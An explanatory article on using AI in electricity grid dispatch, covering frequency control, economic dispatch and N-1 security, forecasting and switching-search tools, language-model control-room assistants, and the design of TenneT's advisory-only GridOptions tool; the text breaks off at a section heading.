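# AI in electricity grid dispatch: human override and dependence on the system

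## How electricity dispatch works and where people decide

Electricity dispatch means deciding how much each power plant, battery or flexible consumer produces or uses, now and in the coming hours. On a transmission grid, the high-voltage network that carries power across a country or region, this is the job of the grid operator, the organisation that runs the network. Its dispatchers, who staff the control room day and night, make the decisions. They have used computers since the 1950s, but artificial intelligence (AI) is more recent. AI is software whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data or simulated experience, and much less from equations written by engineers. It now forecasts demand and sunshine, recommends remedies for overloaded lines and, in some places, carries out decisions.

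Grid operators that adopt such software generally let the dispatcher override it, which means rejecting, changing or stopping what the system proposes or does. How useful this power is depends on how much time, information and practice the dispatcher has. Dependence on the system develops more slowly. Over the years, a control room may shape its staffing, reserves and habits around the system, which makes it harder to switch off. The limits on override and the degree of dependence both vary a good deal from one decision to another, because the physics of the grid means that people can make some decisions but not others.

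### From milliseconds to the day ahead

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so production has to match consumption continuously. The grid's frequency shows whether the two match. The large generators on an interconnected grid spin in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the alternating current, nominally 50 hertz in Europe and 60 in North America. When consumers draw more than the plants produce, the missing energy comes from the spinning generators, so they slow down and the frequency falls. A surplus speeds them up and raises the frequency.

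The first responses to a fault or the loss of a power plant are automatic and involve nobody in the control room. When a fallen tree short-circuits a line, relays at its ends detect the fault and open the circuit breakers, typically in about a tenth of a second. If a large power plant fails instead, the spinning masses of all the other plants release some of their energy, which slows the fall in frequency. Governors, the speed controllers on the plants, then raise output. They act within milliseconds to seconds, much faster than any dispatcher, according to the *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the continent's reliability standards. Governors stop the fall but do not bring frequency back to its normal value. If frequency keeps dropping and reaches a preset level, other relays cut off blocks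 of consumers within fractions of a second.

Restoring frequency is the task of automatic generation control, a program that adjusts selected plants over the following minutes. At least every six seconds it computes a number, the area control error:

error = (actual export − scheduled export) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

B is the area's obligation to support frequency, expressed as a negative number of megawatts per tenth of a hertz. The formula also includes a small correction for faulty meters. In an example from NERC, an area should be importing 300 MW but is importing 310, frequency is 60.01 Hz, and B is −50. The error is −10 + 5 = −5 MW, so the program automatically signals the area's plants to produce 5 MW more.

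European grid operators buy the same kind of service as separate products. The fastest reserve must be fully available within 30 seconds, and the automatic reserve that relieves it within five minutes, according to SMARD, the German regulator's electricity-market data site. The fastest reserve can serve as a safety net again only once the slower one has taken over, as the Austrian grid operator APG explains. If the automatic reserve is too small for the disturbance, a person at the grid operator requests an amount of manual reserve. On the European platform for these reserves, suppliers have 12.5 minutes to deliver it, according to *FAQ from Stakeholder Workshops*. The energy that all these reserves supply at short notice to close a gap is called balancing energy.

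Over the next hours, the dispatcher's main concern shifts from the total amount of power to where it flows. A line may be heading for overload even when production matches consumption. The dispatcher can then change the planned output of plants on either side of the bottleneck, which is called redispatch and costs money. Another option is a switching action, which changes how lines and substations are connected so that the power takes a different route.

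Large plants need hours to start, so someone has to decide a day ahead which ones will run, a step engineers call unit commitment. In American markets, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Value of Economic Dispatch* (2005), the optimisation accounts for start-up costs, minimum output and how quickly plants can change their output, and the orders go out at around five or six in the evening. The next day, a second calculation, usually repeated every five minutes, sets the output of the plants that are running.

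### Economic dispatch as a formula

That second calculation is economic dispatch. It looks for the cheapest way of meeting demand that the plants and the lines can physically deliver. Chen, in *Security Constrained Economic Dispatch (SCED) Overview*, a paper that an engineer at the American grid operator PJM wrote for its counterpart in Alberta, sets it out as an optimisation problem. In simplified form:

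Minimise the total cost Σ cᵢPᵢ, subject to

- power balance: Σ Pᵢ = demand + losses
- plant limits: minimumᵢ ≤ Pᵢ ≤ maximumᵢ
- ramping: Pᵢ moves no further from its present value than plant i can manage in the interval
- line limits: |F(k,s)| ≤ maximum(k), for every line k in every situation s

Pᵢ is the output of plant i in megawatts, cᵢ is its price per megawatt-hour, and F(k,s) is the flow on line k in situation s. The flow is, to a good approximation, a weighted sum of the plants' outputs, where each weight is the change in the line's flow for each extra megawatt from that plant. The full version also reserves some spare capacity in the same calculation.

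The ramping condition can change which plants run, and the price, even when no line is full. Chen gives an example with three plants in which demand rises by 50 MW in ten minutes. The cheapest plant is already at its maximum. The next cheapest, at $30 per megawatt-hour, can increase its output by only 4 MW a minute, so it covers 40 MW and a plant at $35 supplies the last 10. The system-wide price rises to $35 for that interval. If demand then stays level, the $30 plant catches up ten minutes later and the price drops back.

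The "situations" in the line limits are there to keep the grid secure. Situation zero is the grid as it stands, and each of the others is the grid after the loss of one element, such as a line, a transformer or a plant. The N-1 rule requires flows to stay within limits in all of these situations, N being the number of elements in service. In Europe this rule is law under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), which requires that the elements left in operation after such a loss can cope with the new situation without breaching any limit. Each grid operator must also simulate its list of possible losses at least every 15 minutes. The American practice that the U.S. Department of Energy describes also requires the grid to be ready for the next loss within 30 minutes of losing one element.

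### An illustrative example with two areas

This example uses invented numbers and ignores losses in the wires. Plant A, in the west, can produce 400 MW at €20 per megawatt-hour. In the east, plant B can produce 300 MW at €50, and plant C can produce 200 MW at €90. All 600 MW of demand is in the east. Two parallel circuits of 300 MW each connect the areas.

With no limit on the line, the cheapest dispatch runs A at full output and takes the remaining 200 MW from B. Each circuit then carries 200 MW, below its 300 MW rating. But if one circuit fails, all 400 MW shift to the other and overload it. Under N-1 security, the two circuits together may therefore carry only 300 MW, half their combined rating, so A must generate 100 MW less and B 100 MW more.

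Suppose a dispatcher finds a switching action in the eastern substations that opens another path through a neighbouring network. If a circuit failed, 50 MW would flow along that path, so the secure limit rises to 350 MW.

| Case | A (west) | B (east) | C (east) | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No line limit | 400 MW | 200 MW | 0 | €18,000 |
| N-1 secure limit of 300 MW | 300 MW | 300 MW | 0 | €21,000 |
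| Limit of 350 MW after switching | 350 MW | 250 MW | 0 | €19,500 |

Keeping the grid secure costs €3,000 an hour, and the switching action saves half of that without burning fuel. Each extra megawatt of secure limit is worth €30 an hour, the difference between B's price and A's. The optimisation software produces this figure as a by-product, and grid operators use it to identify which bottleneck is worth a dispatcher's attention.

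Plant C does not run in normal operation, but the grid needs it in case B fails. If that happens, A can increase its output to 400 MW and C to 200 MW, which is just enough to meet demand. The line then carries more than its secure limit, so the dispatcher has to find another 100 MW in the east (50 MW with the switching action) before the grid is safe against a further loss.

Switching isn't always the best remedy, because opening and closing breakers wears equipment and can go wrong. The European Commission tells grid operators to weigh the risk of a failure or short circuit from such changes when they choose a remedy. They must also prefer remedies that are effective and economical, and activate them as close to real time as the preparation allows. These instructions can conflict, because a dispatcher who waits for a better forecast has less time to act on it.

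### What computers already did

*Power System Control Centers* (Wu, Moslehi and Bose, 2005) traces the use of machines to solve the formula to the 1950s, when analog computers handled both frequency control and economic dispatch. Digital computers took over in the 1960s and could also open and close breakers remotely. After the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States, the investigating commission urged utilities to give control centres a fast way to check how close the grid was to its limits. This led in the 1970s to the energy management system, the control-room software that collects measurements, estimates the grid's state and checks its security.

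Dispatch is a chain of steps that begins with measurements of voltage, power and breaker positions, which substations typically send every two seconds. These readings are never quite consistent, because meters drift and messages get lost. A program called the state estimator therefore calculates the state of the grid that best fits all of them. It minimises the sum of the squared differences between the actual readings and the readings that state would produce, giving more weight to the more accurate meters.

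The two-area grid provides an example, again with invented numbers. The meters on the two circuits read 150 MW each, which puts the transfer at exactly the secure limit of 300 MW. But the meter at plant A, which supplies only these circuits, reads 330 MW. If all three meters are equally reliable, the best fit is 160 MW on each circuit and 320 MW from the plant, with each reading off by 10 MW. The grid is therefore probably 20 MW over its secure limit, which a dispatcher looking only at the line meters would have missed.

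Contingency analysis uses this estimate to compute the power flows that would follow each possible loss of equipment. Economic dispatch also starts from it, so an error in the estimate affects every later step. Under European law, a failure of a grid operator's essential tools that lasts more than 30 minutes counts as an emergency in its own right.

All of this is classical optimisation and automatic control. Europe's shared platform for automatic reserves solves its selection problem every four seconds. *Update on Balancing Platforms* (2026), a presentation to market participants, reports that the continent's balancing platforms together produced an economic surplus of more than €1,185 million in 2025. None of this needed machine learning. Estimates of what AI adds to dispatch should therefore use these existing systems as the baseline, since comparing AI with a dispatcher working by hand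 overstates its benefit.

### What AI adds

Optimisation software solves the problem it is given, but people still have to formulate that problem and decide what to do when it has no solution. *A-CPES* (2026), a proposed framework for AI agents in energy systems, lists work that automation has left to people: choosing which optimisation to run, working out why a case is infeasible, turning a solution into correctly ordered switching instructions, and gathering information that no single model holds. *A-CPES* argues that this workload grows with the grid while the number of licensed dispatchers cannot. That description of the gap seems right, but the proposal that AI agents should take over the whole process at once is much more contentious.

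Learned methods appeal even for the mathematical parts of dispatch, such as choosing which breakers to open or close. A solver can quickly handle the outputs of thousands of plants because they vary smoothly. But a breaker is either open or closed, so thirty breakers allow more than a billion combinations, each of which changes all the flows. Dispatchers have traditionally relied on experience and a few simulations to find a good combination. An AI system trained on a simulated grid can propose candidates within seconds.

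AI can also enter dispatch through forecasting. Balancing energy must cover every megawatt of forecasting error. Swissgrid (2026), the Swiss grid operator, reports that activation of its automatic reserve fell by 22 percent between the first ten months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, and names better solar forecasts as one of the key measures behind the industry's progress. It does not attribute the improvement to AI, but the figure suggests how far a better forecast can reduce the need for balancing energy, whatever method produces it.

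Language models add the ability to work with text and software tools. In *eGridGPT*, a design from a US national laboratory, Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024) note that the North American reliability standards alone ran to 1,926 pages, and that dispatchers may need a passage from them within minutes. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) describes agents that translate an engineer's request into calls to a grid simulator, which still does the physics calculations, and then summarise the results.

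It usually should, because the two kinds of software fail differently. For the two-area problem, a classical solver returns the €21,000 dispatch and a proof that no cheaper dispatch satisfies the constraints. A neural network trained on thousands of past solutions might answer faster, but nothing in its training guarantees that it respects the limit. It might put plant A at 304 MW, which is nearly right but insecure. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026), a set of slides from the same laboratory, lists AI's probabilistic answers as an obstacle to adoption, because the grid follows physical laws. Confidentiality agreements also keep most grid data away from developers, and rare extreme events are missing from the data used to train models.

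The solver's proof holds only for the model that engineers gave it. If a line rating in that model is wrong, the solver can return an insecure dispatch and still prove it optimal. It is often sensible to have the AI propose a dispatch and the energy management system's contingency analysis check it.

Even an AI that only forecasts affects dispatch. If it predicts 570 MW of demand in the two-area example and actual demand is 600 MW, the solver will work correctly from the forecast but schedule B for 30 MW too little, and reserves will have to fill the gap. No dispatcher will have approved the error, because the system never presented it as a decision.

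### Advisory, approval and automatic mode

An AI system that proposes actions, rather than only forecasting, works in one of three modes. The important difference between them is what has to happen before the system's output changes the grid.

In advisory mode the AI recommends, and a dispatcher enters the action separately, through the ordinary controls. GridOptions, a tool in use in a grid operator's control room, works this way. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, describe how it looks up to 24 hours ahead for lines that will become congested and offers several different plans, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Carrying one out is entirely the dispatcher's business. (The tool's core is a search method that keeps a varied set of good plans instead of a single best one. That is arguably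 nearer to optimisation than to learning, and the label "AI" is a little generous.)

In approval mode, the AI prepares an action that runs only after a dispatcher confirms it. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) presents a research prototype that adapts an agent trained to control a grid on its own. The software monitors the grid, suggests switching actions in under three seconds, and applies the one the dispatcher confirms. A dispatcher can confirm an action with one click without understanding it, whereas entering it step by step, as in advisory mode, requires at least enough understanding to do so. Some classical software already works with this kind of approval. At PJM, a dispatcher approves the five-minute economic dispatch before it goes to the plants.

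In automatic mode, the AI acts within set limits while a dispatcher supervises and can stop it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on governing AI in critical infrastructure, describes the supervisor's powers as monitoring, interrupting, overriding and taking back control. An example from balancing is Swissgrid's Optimizer, which the agenda of the company's *BGM Partner Meeting 2025* (2025) calls a "Balancing Energy Autopilot". Automatic generation control has operated on the same terms for decades, which is a reason not to treat automatic action as alarming in itself. But its rule fits on one line, and an engineer can work out in advance what it will do, which is seldom possible with a trained system.

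Leyli-abadi and colleagues instead distinguish full human control with AI assistance, joint decision-making, and full AI-based control. Their middle category includes people and software working on the same task in parallel. Classifying systems by the path from output to action is more useful for judging override, because an engineer can inspect that path.

The mode is set for each decision, so one product can combine several. In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a language-model assistant for transmission control rooms needs approval for any action with side effects, while the figures it shows come directly from the calculation software. The timescale of a decision also rules out some modes. A dispatcher has hours to consider tomorrow's congestion and can use any of the three modes, but would have to give 900 confirmations an hour to approve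 every cycle of a process that repeats every four seconds.

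## Choosing which dispatch decisions to support with AI

The mode is chosen separately for each decision, so a grid operator first has to choose which decisions to support with AI. Four tests help: how much time a person has before the output takes effect, whether a power-flow calculation can check it, whether the dispatcher can reverse the action, and how serious an error would be. A power-flow calculation works out the flow on every line from the plants' outputs and the demand. Idaho National Laboratory's *Welcome to COGNITO*, a self-assessment guide for grid operators, likewise matches uses of AI to their consequences and to the maturity of the technology. The main candidates are forecasting, fast approximations of the optimal dispatch, the search for switching actions, and language-model assistants.

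### Forecasting demand, wind and solar

Most of the AI that energy companies had tried or deployed by mid-2025 did forecasting, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. A forecasting model learns from past records that pair what people knew beforehand, such as the temperature and the hour, with what then happened. The simplest kind fits a straight line through the records. A decision tree sorts past hours by a series of questions (is it a weekday, is it above 30 degrees?) and predicts the average of the hours with the same answers. A random forest averages many such trees, each built from a different part of the data, so one tree's errors have less effect on the forecast.

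Wind power is harder to forecast than demand. Below a turbine's maximum, output grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so overestimating wind speed by 10 percent means overestimating output by about 33 percent (1.1³ ≈ 1.33). A trained model can learn to correct weather forecasts that usually overestimate the wind at a particular site. Solar forecasts depend mostly on clouds, which can cross a solar farm in minutes.

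ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes two learned forecasting tools deployed by ERCOT, which manages about 90 percent of the electric load in Texas. One forecasts the energy stored in batteries and the other forecasts the consumption of large flexible loads. Both forecast two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps, and they update every hour. Seven models each make a prediction, and the tool averages them. A separate neural network designed for sequences adds a forecast for some extreme weather. Stored energy is worth forecasting because a 100 MW battery that is empty by the evening peak cannot help meet demand.

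### Learned approximations of the optimal dispatch

A learned approximation replaces the solver's search with a single prediction. Developers use classical software to solve thousands of dispatch problems with different demand and available plants, then train a neural network to predict the solver's answer from those conditions. The network produces a dispatch almost instantly, but a repair step has to follow in case that dispatch breaks a limit.

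One common repair looks for the nearest dispatch that satisfies all the conditions:

Minimise Σ (Pᵢ − predictionᵢ)², subject to the power balance, the plant limits and the line limits

Suppose, in the two-area grid again, with its secure limit of 300 MW and demand of 600 MW, that the network predicts 304 MW from plant A, 294 from B and nothing from C. This exceeds the secure limit by 4 MW and falls 2 MW short of demand. The repair sets A to 300, B to 297 and C to 3. This dispatch satisfies every limit but costs €21,120 an hour, €120 more than the true optimum, because the repair picks the nearest valid dispatch regardless of price. If plant C cannot run below 50 MW, the repaired dispatch is unusable. Whether C is off or producing at least 50 MW is a yes-or-no condition, and such conditions make unit commitment slow to solve.

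The repair is an optimisation too, so the method saves time only when repairing is easier than solving from scratch. The gain is probably small for live five-minute dispatch, since classical solvers already finish in time. Studies that need many cases have more to gain. ERCOT has to restrict its real-time studies because its most detailed dispatch calculation takes too long. It lists machine learning as a possible way to speed this up but has no such tool in use. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) ran a competition until March 2026 to make long-term simulation studies faster, in which entrants trained models on data from the Irish power system to predict unit commitment.

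The largest public funding for such models comes from the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up research with AI. It had 297 projects across all fields after its first year, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). One of its stated challenges is the grid, where the department hopes to make planning, operations and security decisions up to 20 to 100 times faster.

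Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Brookhaven Lab to Lead $14M AI Project for Nation's Electric Grid* describes a three-year, $14.2 million project to build a foundation model for the grid. A foundation model is a large model trained on varied data that engineers can adapt to several tasks (National Laboratory of the Rockies, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*). The project aims to simulate a billion scenarios in 24 hours. New York's grid operator and several utilities are partners, but the scenarios mainly concern where new loads can connect, which is a planning question. ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026) also describes a scenario-planning tool. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Genesis Mission does fund some tools to support dispatchers in real time, but it offers little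 that a grid operator could install this year.

### Searching for switching actions

The number of switching combinations is very large even if the software may combine only a few actions. A grid with n possible switching actions has n! / (k!(n − k)!) ways to choose k of them. With 1,000 possible actions, for example, there are 1,000 ways to choose one, 499,500 ways to choose two and about 166 million ways to choose three. Each candidate must also satisfy N-1 security. If the grid operator checks 1,000 possible losses for each candidate, the three-action search needs about 166 billion power-flow calculations, which would take more than five years at a thousandth of a second each.

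NESO's *Network Topology Optimisation*, a survey by the British grid operator, describes how existing tools narrow this search. They limit which actions the software may consider and how many it may combine, and they use precomputed sensitivities to discard actions that barely affect the problem. A simplified calculation that ignores voltage then ranks the remaining actions, and a full calculation checks the best ones. The simplified calculation is typically within 1 to 2 percent of the full one, though its error can reach about 25 percent. On a network the size of Britain's, the full calculation takes 18 times as long.

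Machine learning can speed up the search in two ways. In reinforcement learning, an agent practises on a simulated grid with historical demand and receives a reward when its switching relieves an overload, until it can pick good actions without searching. A graph neural network represents the grid as points joined by lines and passes information between neighbouring points. After training on the results of classical solvers, it can predict an effective configuration directly. Both are very fast once trained, but NESO says they need cleaned historical data, adapt badly when the network changes, and become less accurate in situations not covered in their training. Their poor adaptation is awkward for a control room because maintenance changes the network nearly every day.

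The survey found partly developed switching tools in operation at 13 grid operators, but only a handful of operators are in the early stages of using machine learning for this, and the survey team interviewed nine. In most cases a support team runs the software and advises the control room, and the tools are not integrated with the energy management system. At TenneT, however, dispatchers consult the GridOptions tool themselves. No tool yet handles overloads, voltage and stability together, automatically and at scale.

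The savings also come mostly from classical optimisation. NESO's *NIA Project Close Down Report Document* (2025) cites $100 million saved in North America with a tool from the vendor NewGrid, and the survey attributes savings of this size to basic tools. NESO estimates that searching over two or three actions at once could save Britain 1 to 3 percent of balancing costs, or up to £75 million a year. University studies have found that the cost of managing congestion could fall by up to half, but the calculations took a long time and required more simultaneous actions than a dispatcher could carry out. Because the actions in an optimised set depend on one another, a dispatcher who carries out two of three may get none of the expected benefit, and changing part of a proposal requires a new calculation. NESO aims to have a first version of its own tool, limited to overloads, by March 2028.

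### Language-model assistants

The California Independent System Operator (California ISO) receives hundreds of written requests a day to take lines and plants out of service, mostly for maintenance. Each approval changes which lines and plants the dispatcher will have available, and a mistake in a request can carry through to real-time operation. In 2025, California ISO began piloting an assistant called Genie with the software vendor OATI.

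*Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes software that first retrieves relevant past requests and operating procedures, then gives them to the language model along with the question, so that the answer can cite its sources. People still make the final decision. According to Latitude Media, the vendor divided the work among specialised agents. One extracts keywords from free-text notes and flags discrepancies, another finds similar past outages, and others write nightly summaries. The vendor held listening sessions with more than 200 staff before building the agents, and in July 2025 California ISO was testing four agents one at a time.

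Khuhro (2026), in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that the assistant is now in daily use and analyses more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes each night, before the reviewers start work. Khuhro is a senior vice-president at OATI, so this is the vendor's account of its own product. He also estimates that analysts spend about 40 hours reviewing the requests for each day of outages. He does not say how many of those hours the assistant saves, and the eight-minute figure does not show this because people still review the requests.

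Alarms are a second source of text, and a storm can set off a thousand of them in an hour. EPRI has built an assistant called aLLarMa that answers plain-English questions about alarms with a network diagram, a table and a written explanation. It can run on a laptop with no internet connection. It also keeps the grid data separate from the language model, which EPRI says eliminates invented answers. This separation may well stop the model from making up alarms, but it's harder to see how it would stop the model from misinterpreting a question and retrieving the wrong ones. A public demonstration version has also suggested basic actions since 2026.

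eGridGPT, still a research project at a US laboratory, combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid that the model can experiment on. *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (Kroposki, 2025) shows an alarm tool from the project that prompts the dispatcher with yes-or-no questions. In one example, the questions are whether to restart a failed data link, re-run the power flow, and redispatch plants through automatic generation control. The dispatcher answers each with a Y or an N, although re-running the power flow changes nothing on the grid and redispatch changes the output of power plants. A grid operator that adopted such a tool would therefore do better to assess each question separately than to approve the assistant as a whole.

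Other assistants operate grid software for the user. Argonne National Laboratory has built GridMind, a research assistant that works across several tools and explains its recommendations. EPRI's Raphson drafts a plan for an engineer to approve, then sets up batches of simulations and writes the report. In one experimental mode, it works in rounds, each starting from the files the last one left. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* that errors can accumulate from one round to the next in long chains of this kind, though in a planning study an engineer has time to catch them.

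### Dispatch AI in China

China's grid companies are testing many of the same ideas. China Daily (2025) reports that State Grid's Jiaxing company uses an AI "virtual chief dispatcher" called Qihang. On July 30, 2025, a few hours after a typhoon came ashore, the dispatcher on duty used it to handle a tripped line. Qihang advises on the local distribution network, where a fault affects far fewer people than one on the transmission grid. China Southern Power Grid (2026) promotes an agent that writes a distribution-network plan in ten minutes. China Daily (2026) quotes a Chinese academician as saying that language models and reinforcement learning have achieved practical results in predicting demand.

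The research goes further into dispatch itself. GAIA is a version of Meta's LLaMA2 language model trained for power dispatch (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024, *GAIA*). Its developers simulated grids under thousands of random demand patterns, solved each case with classical software, and turned the results into training questions and answers. They added material from digitised technical documents, with further questions written by GPT-4. The published version, *A large language model for advanced power dispatch* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), covers adjusting plants' output, monitoring the grid, and restarting it after a total blackout.

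For its monitoring task, GAIA was trained on a weaker standard of safety than N-1 security. The simulator disconnected a heavily loaded line and labelled the operation safe if the solver could still find a workable dispatch, whereas N-1 security also requires the grid to withstand the next loss. The 2024 paper compared GAIA with the original LLaMA2, which had not been trained for dispatch. An assistant that simply calls the solver would be a more demanding comparison, since the solver supplied GAIA's training answers.

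Chinese grid companies have an interest in this work. Guangdong Power Grid Company helped fund *Large language model based power dispatch agent framework* (2026). *Power system operational reliability evaluation with retrieval-augmented generation enhanced large language model*, by Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, deals with checking operations against regulations, which now depends heavily on dispatchers' expertise. But none of these examples shows AI choosing the dispatch of a Chinese transmission grid.

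### Applying the four tests

The table gives typical answers. They vary between grids, and a grid operator should work them out for its own.

| Task | Time for a person | Can a power-flow calculation check it? | Can the dispatcher reverse it? | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Minutes to days | No, only later measurements can | Yes, until a plant's start-up deadline passes | Usually extra balancing energy, rarely a shortage |
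| Learned dispatch | Under five minutes live, hours in studies | Yes | Mostly, in the next interval | Small after repair, an overload without it |
| Switching actions | Minutes to a day | Yes for overloads, less fully for stability | Usually, by switching again | Overload or loss of supply |
| Outage requests | Hours to months | Yes, by simulating the grid without the element | Yes, until work begins | A weakened grid or delayed maintenance |
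| Alarm summaries | Seconds to minutes | Only in part | Lost time is gone | A missed or misread fault |
| Running grid studies | Hours or more | Yes for the numbers, no for the choice of study | Yes, a study changes nothing | A bad decision later |

Outage requests pass most easily, because reviewers have time and a simulation can test whether the grid copes without the line. This may explain why a language model reached daily use there first. Switching passes when the software proposes actions for the next day or several hours ahead. It is borderline just after a fault, because existing tools can take 2 to 15 minutes on a large network and the dispatcher still has to judge the result. Learned dispatch passes if every answer goes through the repair and the check, though the solver it would replace already works well.

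Alarm summaries are the least suitable task for AI support. A task can still be suitable if a person has time to think or software can check the answer, but an alarm summary in an emergency has neither safeguard. Dispatchers most want help in emergencies, however, and Kroposki lists "automation especially in emergency condition" among the functions of a future control room. A sensible compromise is to let the assistant group and sort the alarms while the original list stays visible, and to limit its suggested actions to calmer periods.

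### How a forecast can steer the decision

An error in a forecast passes through the solver into the dispatch, as in the two-area example, and so do errors in other input data. ERCOT found that wrong input data for the dispatch calculation caused most of the pricing anomalies in its real-time market, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. The data errors were of many kinds, and ERCOT does not attribute them to AI forecasts. It is now developing a machine-learning tool to spot such anomalies and trace their causes. This is a good use of AI by the same four tests, since a false alarm takes only some of an analyst's time.

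A forecast has the most influence when a decision has a deadline. In a hypothetical case, an area can securely supply 600 MW from its running plants and imports, and one more plant needs six hours to start. The forecast for evening demand is 590 MW, so the plant stays off, but demand turns out to be 620 MW. The dispatcher can see the error by late afternoon and is free to reject the forecast, but by then it is too late to start the plant. The dispatcher must find reserves elsewhere, run the grid insecurely or cut off consumers.

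A forecast that includes its uncertainty leaves more of this decision to people. Suppose starting the plant costs €20,000 and a shortage would cost €200,000. Starting it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a shortage is above 10 percent. A forecast of 590 MW might well come with a 25 percent chance that demand exceeds 600 MW, so the plant should start. A dispatcher who sees only the 590 MW figure can't see that risk and has no reason to question the forecast.

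## Building a system that can only advise

Planning the next day's switching comfortably passes the four tests, and the Dutch grid operator TenneT built GridOptions for this job. The tool can only advise, a limit that depends on how engineers build every stage between the measurements and the breakers. Following one recommendation through those stages helps show how the limit works.

*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes the first version of the system, which covers part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Cheap land there has attracted many solar parks, which send power in directions that dispatchers aren't used to. Each evening, dispatchers check whether the grid will stay within its limits the next day. If it won't, GridOptions suggests how to reconnect substations.

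### A link that only carries data out

Each evening, TenneT's software takes a copy of the next day's grid model, along with forecast production and demand. It runs its calculations on this copy and stores the results in a database, which feeds a web page in the control room. The published design contains no connection from that page to the breakers.

The engineers could instead have given the tool a write path, a connection for sending commands to the control equipment. That would save the dispatcher some work. Without a write path, the worst a software fault can do through the tool is mislead a dispatcher, however badly the AI behaves. A software rule against switching gives weaker protection, because a later update could remove it.

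Because the tool works on a copy of the grid, its advice can go out of date. If a line trips at noon, the previous evening's strategies no longer match the grid. Viebahn and colleagues want to offer the tool at other times of day too, but the calculations must first become faster.

### How GridOptions finds different strategies

Lines in a substation meet at busbars, heavy conductors that serve as a junction. A switch called a coupler joins two busbars. Opening it splits the junction, so power arriving on one side has to reach the other by a different route. A strategy specifies which couplers are open and which lines connect to which busbar at each time step of the day.

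The first version can reconfigure nine substations and open at most three couplers at once. If, for illustration, each substation could be split in ten ways, there would be 90 ways to split one, 3,600 to split two and 84,000 to split three. Over 24 hours, that makes about 2.1 million cases, before any N-1 calculations. The software discards configurations that leave a busbar with fewer than two lines, and those in which a single failure would cut off part of the grid.

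It can work through the rest because it uses the simplified power flow, which ignores voltage, and updates earlier results instead of starting again. For the loss of a line, the update takes one multiplication and one addition:

new flow on line A = old flow on A + factor × old flow on the lost line B

The factor is the share of B's power that shifts to A. It depends on the grid's layout and not on the flows, so the software can reuse it for every hour. In the two-area example with 200 MW on each circuit, the factor is 1 because all of the lost circuit's power shifts to the remaining circuit, which then carries 200 + 1 × 200 = 400 MW.

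The next step, named after the game Tetris, favours configurations that stay secure for many hours in a row, since frequent switching is a burden. The software first picks the configuration that stays secure longest. It then finds the hour that the fewest chosen configurations cover, adds the longest-lasting configuration that covers it, and repeats this until every hour has enough configurations.

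Finally, the software links configurations into strategies for the whole day. Each move from one hour's configuration to the next has a penalty, and a standard route-finding algorithm finds the path with the lowest total penalty. The penalty is a weighted sum of line loading in normal operation, line loading after a failure, the frequency of configuration changes, the number of open couplers, and the amount of switching each change requires.

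The weights can determine which strategy wins. In an invented example, the day has three periods and the grid starts in configuration X, where the busiest line carries 80, 98 and 80 percent of its limit. In configuration Y, it carries 90, 85 and 90 percent. Staying in X all day adds up to 258 points, and the lowest total wins. Using Y only in the middle period adds up to 245 but requires two changes. Switching wins with 249 if each change adds 2 points, but loses with 265 if each adds 10. How much extra loading to accept to avoid a switching action is a matter of judgement, and a tool that gave only one recommendation would leave that judgement to whoever set the weights.

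GridOptions therefore draws many sets of weights at random and keeps the best few strategies for each. It adds strategies that hold one configuration all day. This produces far too many strategies to display, so the software groups them by the substations they change. It keeps the best strategy from each group on each of the five objectives, the best on average, and several with few changes, which leaves about 20 to 30.

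The grouping is useful when a dispatcher has information the software lacks. If a crew is working at one substation, for instance, the dispatcher can look for a strategy that leaves that substation alone, a choice that twenty slightly different versions of the same plan wouldn't offer.

But 20 to 30 new strategies every evening would overload dispatchers, who have to understand a strategy thoroughly before they can use it. The full calculation could also take too long. In its first deployment, GridOptions therefore checked a fixed shortlist of strategies against each day's forecast. The search for new strategies ran separately on past days, and the developers planned to update the list about once a month, after going over new strategies with the dispatchers. This seems a good compromise, since people who know a strategy well are more likely to notice when it looks wrong, but the list won't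 include a strategy that suits only one unusual day.

### Checking each strategy with a second calculation

Before a strategy appears on the screen, a commercial simulator that TenneT already uses in operations calculates the resulting flows in full, including voltage. The calculation covers the normal grid and the N-1 cases, including the failure of a busbar. The dispatcher sees the loadings from this calculation rather than the search's own estimates, which would be quicker to show but less accurate.

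The dispatcher still sees strategies that the check finds would break a limit. In one published example, the alternative strategy removes the overloads in all but one time step, and the table marks values above the warning thresholds in yellow and red. This suits an advisory tool, because an imperfect strategy may still be the best one available and the dispatcher can add redispatch for the remaining hour. A system that carried out its own proposals would need the check to block any that break a limit.

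The search and the simulator use the same grid model and forecast, so both can miss an error in the model or the forecast. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors, and propose testing strategies later on real-time data with the energy management system's own solver.

In the developers' experience, simple strategies can often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent. They also found a significant improvement over the strategies dispatchers often consider, but left a systematic comparison over many days to a later article.

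### What the dispatcher sees and decides

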